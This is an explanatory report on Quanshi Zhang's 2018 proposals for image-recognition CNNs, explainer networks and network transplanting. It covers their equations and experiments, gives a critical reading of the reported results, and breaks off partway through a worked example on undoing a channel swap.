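# Quanshi Zhang's Explainer Networks and Network Transplanting

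## What problem were the two proposals meant to solve?

Explainer networks and network transplanting are methods for making image-recognition networks easier to understand. Quanshi Zhang, Ying Nian Wu, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues posted both online in spring 2018. An explainer network is a second network that rewrites the internal features of a trained network as parts of objects, such as heads and wings. Network transplanting builds one large network from pieces with known functions, cut from smaller trained networks.

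Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from 2014 to 2018, working with Wu and Zhu. He then became an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he led a group on explainable AI at the John Hopcroft Center.

### Filters, feature maps and gradients

Both proposals concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images by sliding small learned pattern detectors over them. Take a CNN that decides whether a photograph shows a bird. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each pattern detector, or filter, is a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. At every place in the image the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the pattern in the weights. Laid out as a grid, these sums form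 the filter's feature map, which shows how strongly the filter responds at each place. In symbols, the number at row $i$ and column $j$ of the feature map is

$$x_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{u,v,m} w_{uvm}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v,\,m}\Big)$$

where $a$ stands for the input numbers, $w$ for the filter's weights and $b$ for a learned constant. The index $m$ runs over the channels of the input, which in the first layer are the three colours. Taking the maximum with zero, a step known as ReLU, discards negative sums.

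One layer may have hundreds of filters, and the next layer takes their stacked feature maps as input. Filters in the low layers mostly respond to edges, colours and simple textures. Filters in higher layers are more likely to respond to something the size of a beak or a wing. A few fully connected layers at the top, which do not slide across their input, combine these responses into a single score for "bird".

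The patterns come from training, in which a program compares the network's score with the right answer and computes an error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many photographs. Researchers also compute gradients of the score with respect to features, to see which features the score depends on, at least for small changes. For example, if raising one number in a feature map by 0.01 would raise the bird score by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to that number is 2.

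Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the teacher is the bird classifier and it gives a photograph a score of 0.93, the student learns to output 0.93 for it too. The student can also learn to reproduce the numbers in one of the teacher's layers. The teacher supplies the targets, so nobody has to label the photographs. Zhang's explainer learns by copying a network's later features, and transplanting relies on matching gradients.

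### What a single filter responds to

Someone who wants to check the bird classifier would like each high-layer filter to represent a single part, such as the beak or a wing, so that a prediction comes with a list of parts and their locations. But Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* that a filter in an ordinary trained CNN usually represents a mixture of object parts. The same filter may respond to an animal's head in one place and its tail in another, and some of its responses may come from texture or noise.

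Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well single filters match single parts. They mapped the strongest 0.5% of each filter's responses back onto the photographs and compared the resulting regions with the dataset's outlines of heads, torsos, legs and tails. A filter matched a part if the overlap between the two regions exceeded 20% of their combined area. Its score was its match rate for the part it matched most often, counting only photographs that contained that part. Over six kinds of animal, the score averaged 0.348 in AlexNet, an early CNN design, and 0.495 in VGG-16, a deeper one.

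A typical filter matched even its best part in only a third to a half of the pictures. That fits the complaint about mixtures, but a filter that responded consistently to fur, or to a part not outlined in the dataset, would also score low.

Users have reason to care how even an accurate classifier reaches its answers, because it may rely on the wrong features. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in their survey of the field, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, give the example of a CNN that estimates attributes of faces. Masking the mouth in a photograph, or pasting in a different mouth, did not much change the network's score for "lipstick". The network was relying on other features that tend to accompany lipstick in the training photographs. Test photographs with the same bias would not reveal this, because those features give the right answer there too.

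The group's earlier remedy, the explanatory graph, leaves the trained CNN unchanged and sorts each filter's mixed responses into separate nodes, one for each part pattern. Its edges record which patterns appear together and their relative positions. Zhang, Wu and Zhu then tried a more direct approach, training filters so that their responses would not be mixed.

### The price of clean filters

Their interpretable CNN has an extra training penalty, the filter loss, which pushes each filter in the high layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, without anyone having to label the parts. The average on the group's own score improved from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet and from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16. But the filters were now trained both to identify the animal and to respond to a single part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that the design "may decrease the discrimination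 power a bit", meaning the ability to tell categories apart.

Their accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Pascal VOC Part dataset for three CNN designs. In the single-category test the network had to tell one kind of animal from everything else, and in the six-category test it had to choose among six kinds.

| Design | Single category, ordinary | Single category, interpretable | Six categories, ordinary | Six categories, interpretable |
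|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 94.17 | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 95.47 | 78.15 | 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 89.71 | 91.60 |

Across all their datasets, the interpretable version was less accurate in each of the twelve single-category comparisons, by 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. The largest drop, for VGG-16, more than tripled the error rate, from 1.34% to 4.61%. The interpretable version was more accurate in all eight multi-category comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggested that filters that acquire a clear meaning early make the rest of training easier. They also gave the interpretable networks an extra convolutional layer, so neither the drops nor the gains in accuracy can be attributed to the filter loss alone.

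Zhang's papers cite *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, for the general claim that interpretability and accuracy can conflict. Bau's group took the features $f(x)$ from a middle layer and multiplied them by a random rotation $Q$, which blends all the channels. The layers above can undo the rotation exactly, since $g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$, so the rotated network has the same discriminative power as the original, but fewer of its individual units matched concepts that people recognise. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the group retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated features, compared with 51.9% on unrotated ones.

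This experiment shows that a network can be accurate without being interpretable, but not that making a network interpretable lowers its accuracy. If the two properties are independent, a network might gain clean filters without losing accuracy. The evidence that interpretability lowers accuracy comes from the group's own single-category tests. The trade-off Zhang set out to escape therefore existed in some settings, but in others interpretability left accuracy unchanged or even improved it.

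### Two answers, one for features and one for structure

The explainer avoids the trade-off by leaving the original network unchanged. In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) attached the explainer to a middle layer of the trained network, which they called the performer. In the bird classifier, the explainer would turn that layer's mixed feature maps into maps for single parts of a bird. The performer still produces the bird score, and its accuracy cannot fall because none of its weights change.

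There is also a practical argument for this arrangement. Interpretable CNNs need special losses, and other interpretable designs need special structures, but most existing CNNs have neither. Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) point out in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)* that understanding a network that is already trained requires a method that can be added afterwards. However, the tidy part features belong to the explainer, so using them to understand the performer requires showing that the explainer captures what the performer computes.

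Clean features would still leave the user with one undivided network. If engineers train a single CNN to recognise and outline fifty kinds of animal, its weights for birds are mixed with its weights for dogs, and no one can identify the part that does the outlining. To address this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Network Transplanting* a network made of modules. Some modules each extract features of one kind of object, others each perform one task, and small adapters join them. If one laboratory has a network that classifies birds and another has one that outlines cats, an engineer could in principle exchange modules between them to also obtain a network that classifies cats and one that outlines birds.

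Zhang and colleagues compared network transplanting to building with LEGO, and much of their case for it was economic. Training one network for many tasks ordinarily requires labelled photographs for every pairing of category and task before training begins. A hundred categories and ten tasks would make a thousand pairings. Transplanting would let the network take in one category at a time. Institutions could train their own small networks and send them to a central site, which is usually cheaper than collecting and sending the training photographs. Because the existing modules stay fixed, learning a new category could not cause catastrophic forgetting, a common failure in which new training damages what a network has already learned.

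"Interpretable" means something different in each proposal. The explainer is meant to show what a network's features represent, without changing the network's structure. A transplant net makes each module's purpose clear, but the filters inside a module, such as one for birds, could be as mixed as those in any other CNN.

### The larger programme

The idea of merging networks predates the transplanting paper. In their survey, submitted to the journal *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* in December 2017, Zhang and Zhu suggested that interpretable features might one day make it possible to combine several CNNs into one universal network. They also hoped that interpretability would give people grounds to trust a prediction, let engineers debug a network by the meaning of its features, and let a network learn from a handful of labelled examples because a person could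 direct it to the relevant parts.

Their evidence was strongest for learning from few examples. With three labelled examples of each object part, the explanatory graph located parts in new photographs with about a third less error than the next best method. Another of the group's methods, in which a program chooses which photographs to ask a person about, matched or beat a standard detector with between a sixth and a third of the usual part labels. Both results concern finding parts of objects. Zhang and Zhu had no experiment yet for the universal network, which was still a prospect.

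Zhang presented the explainer and transplanting together on 16 January 2019, in an online talk for VALSE, the Vision and Learning Seminar. The abstract in VALSE's announcement, *20190116-03 可解释性AI专题* (2019), lists four challenges, and the slides cover them in order. They begin with the explanatory graph and the interpretable CNN, then present the explainer as the answer to the conflict between interpretability and discrimination power, and transplanting as the way to build a modular universal network.

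In his slides *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, Zhang objected that existing visualisation methods show only the most salient information in a network. He wanted to explain most of the information, "e.g. 70%--90%", and to quantify the explanation. In one slide's example, 90% of the information is interpretable, with 83% representing object parts and 7% textures, and the other 10% is not. These figures illustrate the goal and are not measurements. The explainer could not have produced them, because it separates part features from everything else and has no separate category for textures. Zhang also said that no one will ever accurately explain 100% of the information in a deep network.

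The same slides use an invented traffic accident to show the purpose of such an explanation. After the accident, a person asks why the computer planned its route and gets a list of what each filter detected: a tree, a person, a road, another road. The person sees that the road reported by filter 4 is actually a river, and so knows which part of the network to repair. The list is useful only if each filter has a single meaning.

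### Dates, versions and authors

Zhang, Yu Yang, Wu and Zhu posted the transplanting paper on 26 April 2018. The same four and Yuchen Liu of the University of California, Irvine, posted the explainer paper on 18 May. When the group revised the transplanting paper in December 2018, they added Qian Yu of the University of California, Berkeley, as an author and no longer listed Zhu.

Both papers then went to a workshop on network interpretability at AAAI-19, the January 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Honolulu. AAAI (2019) lists both as extended abstracts, a format of two to four pages. The explainer abstract is by Zhang, Yang and Wu. *Network Transplanting (extended abstract)* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) has the same four authors as the December revision. Zhang's slides from eleven days before the workshops opened still credit Zhu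 on both. AAAI's programme lists Zhang as one of the workshop's three organisers, with Lixin Fan of Nokia and Bolei Zhou, so acceptance there is weak evidence of outside scrutiny.

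## How does an explainer network work, and how much does it explain?

An explainer converts the performer's feature maps into maps that each represent a single object part, then uses them to reconstruct the features the performer computes next. Zhang's group reasoned that if the reconstructed features match the performer's own, the conversion lost little information.

### One photograph, two tracks

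When a VGG-16 performer trained to tell birds from everything else processes a photograph of a bird, its second-to-last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid. The explainer passes a copy of these maps through two parallel tracks.

The interpretable track represents object parts. It has two convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU and a mask. The mask finds the strongest response in each feature map and multiplies the map by weights that shrink with distance from that peak and turn negative further out. It then sets all negative values to zero. With the settings from the group's interpretable CNN, at most 25 of the 196 positions stay above zero, in a diamond around the peak. If a filter responds strongly to a bird's head and less strongly to its tail, the mask keeps only the head response.

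The ordinary track has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a pooling step that shrinks the maps, but no mask. It carries features that do not correspond to parts, such as plumage texture. Zhang and colleagues included it to reduce the risk of presenting textures or noise as parts.

The explainer then mixes the two tracks:

$$x_{\text{enc}} = p \cdot x_{\text{interp}} + (1-p) \cdot x_{\text{ordin}}$$

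The mixing weight $p$ is a single learned number between 0 and 1. Normalisation layers first bring the two tracks to a comparable scale. Without them, $p$ would mean little, because even at $p = 0.9$ an ordinary track with values 90 times as large as the other track's would contribute ten times as much to the sum.

Finally, a decoder with two fully connected layers uses the mixture to reconstruct the features of two later layers of the performer, fc6 and fc7. The group could feed the reconstructed fc7 features back into the performer to see whether it still recognised the bird. The decoder started with the performer's own weights for these two layers, and the first interpretable layer started with the weights of the performer's last convolutional layer, so the explainer began training as a partial copy of the performer.

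### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the explainer to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = \sum_{l} \lambda_{l}\,\lVert x_{l} - x_{l}^{*} \rVert^{2} \;-\; \eta \log p \;+\; \sum_{f} \lambda_{f}\,\text{Loss}_{f}(x_{f})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for everything the explainer learns, and $\lambda_l$, $\eta$ and $\lambda_f$ set the weight of each term. The reconstruction term measures how far the rebuilt features $x_l$ are from the performer's features $x_l^*$ in fc6 and fc7. The term $-\eta \log p$ penalises reliance on the ordinary track. It is zero at $p = 1$, about $0.04\eta$ at $p = 0.96$ and about $0.69\eta$ at $p = 0.5$. The last term applies the filter loss from the group's interpretable CNN to each interpretable filter $f$.

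The filter loss contributes little to the training gradient. The group rescaled it during training so that its average gradient in the $N$th pass through the photographs was $1/(300N)$ of the gradient from reconstruction, or 1/300 in the first pass and 1/3000 in the tenth.

### The filter loss on a 3 × 3 map

To see how the filter loss favours a single part, suppose a filter's feature map is only 3 × 3, so that the part could be in nine places. Zhang and colleagues defined a positive template for each place, a grid that describes the ideal map when the part is there. The entry at row $i$ and column $j$ of the template for location $\mu$ is

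$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

where $n$ is the width of the map, the double bars count the steps across and down from $\mu$, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants. With $\beta = 4$, the templates for the centre and the top left corner are

$$T_{\text{centre}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \\ -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13 \\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{top left}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac13 & -1 \\ -\tfrac13 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

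A tenth, negative template has $-\tau$ everywhere and represents photographs without the part. The masks in the interpretable track are the same positive templates, each centred on the strongest response.

A map's fit to a template is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Suppose one map has a 6 at the centre and zeros elsewhere, as a filter for beaks might produce. Another has the same total response, but split into a 3 at the top left and a 3 at the bottom right, as a filter that mixes heads and tails might produce. With $\tau$ set to 1 for simplicity, they score as follows.

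| Template | 6 at the centre | 3 at top left, 3 at bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 6 | −6 |
| Top left | −6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | −6 | 0 |
| Each of the other two corners | −6 | −6 |
| Middle of each side | −2 | −4 |
| Negative | −6 | −6 |

The concentrated map has one clear match, while the split map fits two templates equally well. The filter loss turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of map $x$ given template $T$ is $p(x|T) = e^{s(x,T)}/Z_T$, where $s$ is the score and $Z_T$ is the sum of $e^{s}$ over all the training maps. If $Z_T$ is the same for all nine positive templates, the centre template has a probability of 99.9% given the concentrated map, and two corner templates have a probability of 48% each given the split map.

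The loss itself is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x,T)\,\big[\log p(x|T) - \log p(x)\big]$$

Here $p(x,T)$ is the probability of map $x$ occurring together with template $T$, and $p(x)$ is the overall probability of map $x$. Mutual information measures how much the feature map reveals about which template applies. With ten equally likely templates, its maximum is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, reached when every map fits exactly one template. A filter that produced the same map for every photograph would score zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that lowering the loss reduces uncertainty about whether the filter's category is in the photograph and about where the part is in the map. In the example, training would push the filter to strengthen one of its two responses and weaken the other.

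The full gradient is slow to compute, so the program uses only the best-fitting template for each map. It first assigns each filter to the category of photographs that activates it most. The target is the positive template around the strongest response for photographs in that category, and the negative template for all others.

### How unsupervised is it?

The explainer learns parts without supervision in the sense that nobody marked a head or a wing for it. The program still needs each photograph's category to choose between a positive and a negative template, although the group said in May 2018 that it used no labels for the photographs. In the single-category experiments, the group also set the scale of the normalisation layers using only photographs of the target animal. In the more careful extended abstract of 2019, Zhang and colleagues claim only to need no annotations of parts or textures.

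The templates also restrict what counts as a part. They reward a filter for responding in one compact spot, at most once per photograph, and to only one kind of animal. A bird's left and right eyes would therefore need separate filters, and the loss treats a shape that repeats across the body as texture. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) state two further assumptions behind the filter loss, that each photograph contains a single target object and that no two categories share a part.

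Members of the group later criticised this narrowness in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), pointing out that filters trained this way can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". Their new method groups filters with similar feature maps instead of using templates, so it can also pick out regions without a fixed shape, such as the sky behind a bird. If a performer relied on sky to recognise birds, an explainer's part filters would be poorly suited to showing this. The group had noted in 2018 that other template shapes were possible, but kept the earlier ones for simplicity.

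### The experiments

The group tested explainers on four CNN designs: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They left out residual and dense networks, whose skip connections mix features from several layers in one map and make it harder to interpret. They used photographs of seven animal categories. Six came from Pascal-Part (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep), and the seventh was the CUB200-2011 collection of about 11,800 bird photographs, with all 200 species treated as one category.

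For each design and animal category, the group trained a performer to tell that animal from everything else, 28 in total. They also trained the three VGG designs to distinguish the six Pascal-Part animals from one another. Then they attached an explainer to each performer and compared the explainer's second interpretable layer with the performer's top convolutional layer.

Their main measure was location instability. For each photograph, they found a filter's strongest response and measured its distance from a labelled landmark, such as the centre of the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. If the filter always responds to the same part, this distance should stay fairly steady from one bird to the next. In symbols, for filter $f$ and landmark $k$,

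$$D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I\left[\frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_k - \mathbf{p}(\hat\mu) \rVert}{\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}}\right]}$$

where $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the landmark's position, $\mathbf{p}(\hat\mu)$ is the position of the strongest response, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the image. The calculation uses the 100 photographs with the strongest responses. The group averaged the result over all filters and three landmarks, which were the head, neck and torso for Pascal-Part and the head, back and tail for CUB.

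The table shows location instability, the mixing weight $p$, and the performer's error rate with its own features and with the rebuilt ones. The Pascal-Part figures for one animal are averages over the six categories.

| Test | Design | Instability, performer | Instability, explainer | $p$ | Errors, own features | Errors, rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.58 | 4.41 | 10.98 |
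| CUB birds | VGG-M | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.86 | 2.66 | 6.84 |
| CUB birds | VGG-S | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 2.76 | 8.53 |
| CUB birds | VGG-16 | 0.137 | 0.049 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| Pascal, one animal | AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.71 | 4.60 | 8.20 |
| Pascal, one animal | VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.097 | 0.81 | 3.18 | 8.58 |
| Pascal, one animal | VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.90 | 2.26 | 10.97 |
| Pascal, one animal | VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.090 | 0.87 | 1.34 | 6.12 |
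| Pascal, six animals | VGG-M | 0.135 | 0.097 | 0.90 | 6.12 | 6.62 |
| Pascal, six animals | VGG-S | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.93 | 5.95 | 6.97 |
| Pascal, six animals | VGG-16 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.86 | 2.03 | 2.17 |

Location instability fell in every comparison. The best result was for VGG-16 on CUB birds, where it dropped from 0.137 to 0.049, or from about 43 pixels to about 16 on a 224 × 224 image.

The group summarised the explainers' instability as 35.7% to 68.8% of the performers'. That range fits the CUB results and the single-animal averages, but not the six-animal test, where the figures were 72%, 78% and 85%.

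The claim that an explainer can rebuild features "without losing much information" has a similar problem. It holds for the six-animal test, where errors rose by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points. The single-category results, which the group put in an appendix, are much worse, with errors rising by 3.6 to 8.7 points. The largest rise was for VGG-S on Pascal-Part, from 2.26% to 10.97%.

The two weaknesses appeared in different tests. VGG-16 on CUB birds had the steadiest filters of all, but its error rate rose more than fivefold. VGG-16 on six animals lost almost no accuracy, but its filters improved the least. These results suggest that clean features and accuracy still conflict, and that the conflict may have moved from the performer into the explainer, though the tests differ in too many ways to establish a cause.

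### Are the filters really steadier?

Some of the fall in location instability probably has little to do with finding parts. Training pushes each filter towards a single peak, and the masks remove competing responses before they reach the second interpretable layer. This doesn't guarantee a low score, because the peak could still fall on the head in one photograph and the tail in the next. But the explainer was built and trained to produce something close to what earns a low score.

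The comparison also favours the explainer because its second interpretable layer is one convolutional layer deeper than the performer's top one. When Zhang and colleagues later tested interpretable CNNs, they included a control with one extra ordinary layer and no masks or filter loss. On CUB birds, that layer alone brought VGG-16 from 0.137 to 0.097, and across the four designs the control achieved 45% to 62% of the explainers' improvement. On single Pascal-Part animals, it achieved only about 9% to 29%.

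Another control kept the masks but dropped the filter loss. VGG-16's average instability on Pascal-Part was 0.094 without it and 0.096 with it, and the differences for the other designs were equally small. Before the masks were applied, the filter loss did raise the share of a VGG-16 filter's response that fell within the masked area, from 0.370 to 0.566. The upper layers of these control networks learned to classify from scratch, whereas an explainer imitates a trained performer, so the controls are only indirect evidence about explainers. Still, they suggest that the masks and the extra depth account for much of the improvement in the explainers' scores.

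Location instability also assumes that an animal's parts keep roughly the same distance from one another. Zhang and colleagues give the snake as a counterexample, since the distance between its head and tail changes as it crawls, and they call the evaluation of filters "still an open problem". They prefer location instability to measuring a filter's overlap with labelled parts because it allows for a filter that represents something without a name, such as half a head.

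### What does p measure?

The group's most striking claim concerns $p$. In the first version of the work, they said that about 80% to 96% of "activation scores" in the VGG explainers came from interpretable features. By the extended abstract, Zhang and colleagues had turned the highest value, 0.9579 for VGG-16 on CUB birds, into a statement about the performer itself: about 96% of its "feature information" could be represented as object parts, and only about 4% came from textures and noise. (The summary table there swaps the headings for the single-animal and six-animal values of $p$. The group's breakdown by animal gives the right order.)

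But the training pushes $p$ upwards. The term $-\eta \log p$ always favours a larger $p$, and only the need to rebuild the performer's features limits it. The final $p$ therefore depends partly on $\eta$, which the group set at 1,000,000 for AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S and at 150,000 for VGG-16. A smaller $\eta$ would probably have given a smaller $p$. In the experiments, the group also applied the filter loss to the mixture of the two tracks, and they acknowledged that this too encouraged a large $p$.

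The number has some meaning, since AlexNet reached only 0.58 on CUB birds under the same $\eta$ that gave VGG-S 0.95. The need to reconstruct the features evidently limited the number more in AlexNet. However, a track's share of the total response is different from its share of the information. The decoder can multiply a small number by a large weight, so 4% of the response might carry details that the performer needs. The rebuilt features always included both tracks, so the error rates do not show how well the part features would do alone. In the case where the group reported 96%, using the rebuilt features raised the error rate from 1.09% to 6.04%.

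### Parts found or parts built?

For one bird network, the group assigned 58 of the explainer's filters to the head, 167 to the neck and 243 to the torso. They then used another of their methods to estimate how much each part contributed to the classification score. A user would naturally read such a list as explaining how the performer recognises birds.

It could also describe what the explainer made from the performer's features. The interpretable track has two trained layers of its own, and each filter can combine all the channels below it. If the performer's feature maps contain enough information to locate a head, the explainer can learn to detect heads even if the performer doesn't represent the head as a unit.

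The group's answer was the reconstruction requirement, which is a serious constraint because the explainer has to match both fc6 and fc7 in VGG-16. Each layer contains 4,096 numbers, so matching them is far harder than matching a single bird score. If the part maps left out information the performer uses later, the match would be worse. On the six-animal test, the performer did almost as well with the rebuilt features as with its own, which is good evidence that the explainer preserved most of what mattered for that task.

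An explainer that preserves the performer's information may still use it differently. The group also trained explainers with a classification loss in place of the reconstruction loss. With VGG-16 on CUB birds, this version had an error rate of 0.90%, lower than the performer's. The group did not count its features as an explanation, because it no longer imitated the performer. But its accuracy shows that a network with the explainer's structure can classify birds well without reproducing the performer's later features, so accuracy alone cannot show that the two networks work alike.

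Researchers have since had the same problem with stand-ins for parts of language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that a stand-in can use its own shortcuts to predict the original network's output. One proposed remedy is to also train the stand-in to match the original's derivatives, so that both respond similarly to small changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for a more independent check, in which researchers manipulate a feature they found through the stand-in and check for the predicted effect in the original network. For the bird classifier, they could suppress the performer's own features where the explainer locates the head, then see whether the bird score falls by as much as the explainer attributes to the head.

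## How does network transplanting work, and how well did it do?

Network transplanting joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. In the resulting transplant net, the lower layers form category modules, such as one for cats, and the upper layers form task modules, such as one for outlining objects. To outline a cat, a user connects these two modules through the adapter for that pair, which converts the cat module's features into a form the task module can use.

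### One transplant, step by step

Suppose a transplant net can already tell whether a photograph shows a dog, and an engineer wants it to recognise cats too. The engineer needs a second network, the teacher, that already recognises cats. The teacher's lower layers form the cat module $f$, and its upper layers form a task module of its own, $g_T$. For a photograph $I$, the cat module produces features $x = f(I)$, and the teacher's score is $g_T(x)$. The engineer connects $f$ to the transplant net's existing task module $g_S$ through an adapter $h$, and trains the adapter until

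$$g_S(h(x)) \approx g_T(x)$$

Both $f$ and $g_S$ stay fixed, because other tasks and categories may depend on them. Once the adapter works, the engineer can discard $g_T$.

Zhang and colleagues cut VGG-16 networks after the first five layers, which were two convolutional layers, two ReLUs and a pooling step. The category module therefore held only two of the network's sixteen layers of weights and produced 64 feature maps. The adapters had one or three convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU. A re-scaling layer in front of the adapters multiplied the features by a constant so that their average size matched that of the features $g_S$ normally received.

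The method needs a teacher, which limits what it can save. The cat teacher has already learned from a full set of labelled photographs, so "ten training samples" counts only those used to train the adapter. A laboratory with only a cat outliner and a bird classifier could not use the method to obtain a cat classifier, because it would have no cat classifier to imitate. It would have to train the adapter on labelled photographs in the ordinary way.

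### Forgotten space

Zhang's group argued that ordinary training works badly for the adapter. The adapter starts with random weights, so its first outputs are unlike the features $g_S$ was trained on. Many of the sums inside $g_S$ may then be negative. ReLU sets those sums to zero, and its derivative there is also zero, so little information about the photograph reaches the score and little useful gradient returns to the adapter. The group called the inputs that $g_S$ blocks in this way the forgotten space of $g_S$.

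When engineers train a whole network from scratch, the upper layers are random too, but some signal gets through, and those layers can adjust to whatever the lower ones produce. With $g_S$ fixed, only the adapter can adjust. Early in training, the adapter may also start mapping very different photographs to nearly the same features, which later training struggles to undo. The group plotted features near the top of the network and found that ordinary training of a three-layer adapter gave weaker and less varied features than their own method.

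Later research on model stitching, which joins parts of trained networks through a small layer, complicates this account. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) credit the idea to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi (2015), whom the transplanting paper does not cite. They joined networks that had started from different random weights and trained only the layer between them, using the ordinary task loss and the full training set. The error rate rose by at most about three percentage points. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) also recovered nearly full accuracy at most layers of a ResNet-20. Their worst join, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the accuracy. By 2025, when *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* appeared,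 training one small layer between two frozen parts was an established procedure, including for VGG-16.

Ordinary training can therefore work even when the upper module is fixed. But these studies had far more labelled photographs than the 10 to 100 in Zhang's tests, and some took extra care with the join. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the weights that best mapped one network's features onto the other's. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) reports that training on the task loss was prone to failure when the two sides' features differed greatly in mean and variance. This supports Zhang's use of a re-scaling layer. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) warns that a poorly trained join can easily disrupt the network around it.

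### Matching simplified gradients

The group's alternative is back-distillation. If the adapter and $g_S$ together compute the same function as $g_T$, then a small change in $x$ must affect both scores equally. The adapter can therefore learn by matching gradients with respect to $x$. Its loss is

$$\text{Loss}(h) = \mathcal{L}(y_S, y^*) + \lambda\,\lVert \alpha D'_S - D'_T \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}(y_S, y^*)$ is the ordinary task loss, which compares the new network's output $y_S$ with the correct answer $y^*$. The group drops this loss when it has no labelled photographs. $D'_S$ is a simplified gradient through the adapter and $g_S$, and $D'_T$ is the corresponding gradient through $g_T$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the two gradients to the same average size, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

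Zhang's group simplified the gradients because true gradients depend on the feature maps. ReLU passes a gradient back only where its input was positive, and max-pooling passes it only to the largest number in each small block. An untrained adapter produces chaotic feature maps, so the true gradients are a poor guide to improving it. The group instead used pseudo-gradients, which ignore the feature maps. To compute them, the group let the gradient pass through each ReLU unchanged, or blocked it at random places that were the same in both networks. It treated max-pooling as average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, and ignored dropout, a training step that switches units off at random. It could also start from random gradients between −1 and 1 at the output instead of the gradient of a particular loss.

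The method can run without labels because its pseudo-gradients depend on the networks' weights and on random numbers, not on what any photograph shows. The re-scaling constant still requires photographs, but they can be unlabelled.

Matching true gradients was already an established technique. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that it is nearly equivalent to training a student $S$ to copy a teacher $T$ on noisy inputs. For a single output and small random noise $\xi$ of scale $\sigma$,

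$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(T(x+\xi) - S(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (T(x)-S(x))^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert \nabla T(x) - \nabla S(x) \rVert^2$$

The student thus learns how the teacher responds to small changes in each photograph, as well as to the photograph itself. Matching gradients helped most when photographs were scarce. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, adding it to ordinary distillation raised accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39% with five photographs per category, but lowered it from 56.65% to 54.57% with all 500.

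Srinivas and Fleuret trained the whole student, whereas Zhang's group trained only an adapter beneath fixed layers. Even so, they found true gradients hard to match in deep networks. Training reduced the mismatch by 25.88% when they matched gradients at the shallowest of four depths, but by only 1.25% at the deepest. Zhang and colleagues argued that the problem would be worse in transplanting, because the fixed task module blocks so much of the signal.

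Pseudo-gradients avoid that obstacle, but they are gradients of a simplified network, so the equivalence with noisy inputs no longer holds. The group did not use true gradient matching as a baseline, so the experiments don't show how much the simplification helped.

### Undoing a channel swap

A small example shows why the random gradients matter. Suppose the adapter receives two channels, $p$ and $q$, but the task module learned with $q$ in the first position and $p$ in the second. The adapter's outputs are

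$$z_1 = ap + bq, \qquad z_2 = cp + dq$$

The correct adapter swaps the channels, with $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$. In this example, the task module computes two scores, $3z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$. In the teacher, where the channels are in the right order, the scores equal $p + 3q$ and $2p + q$.

Matching the gradient of the first score alone gives two equations for four unknowns:

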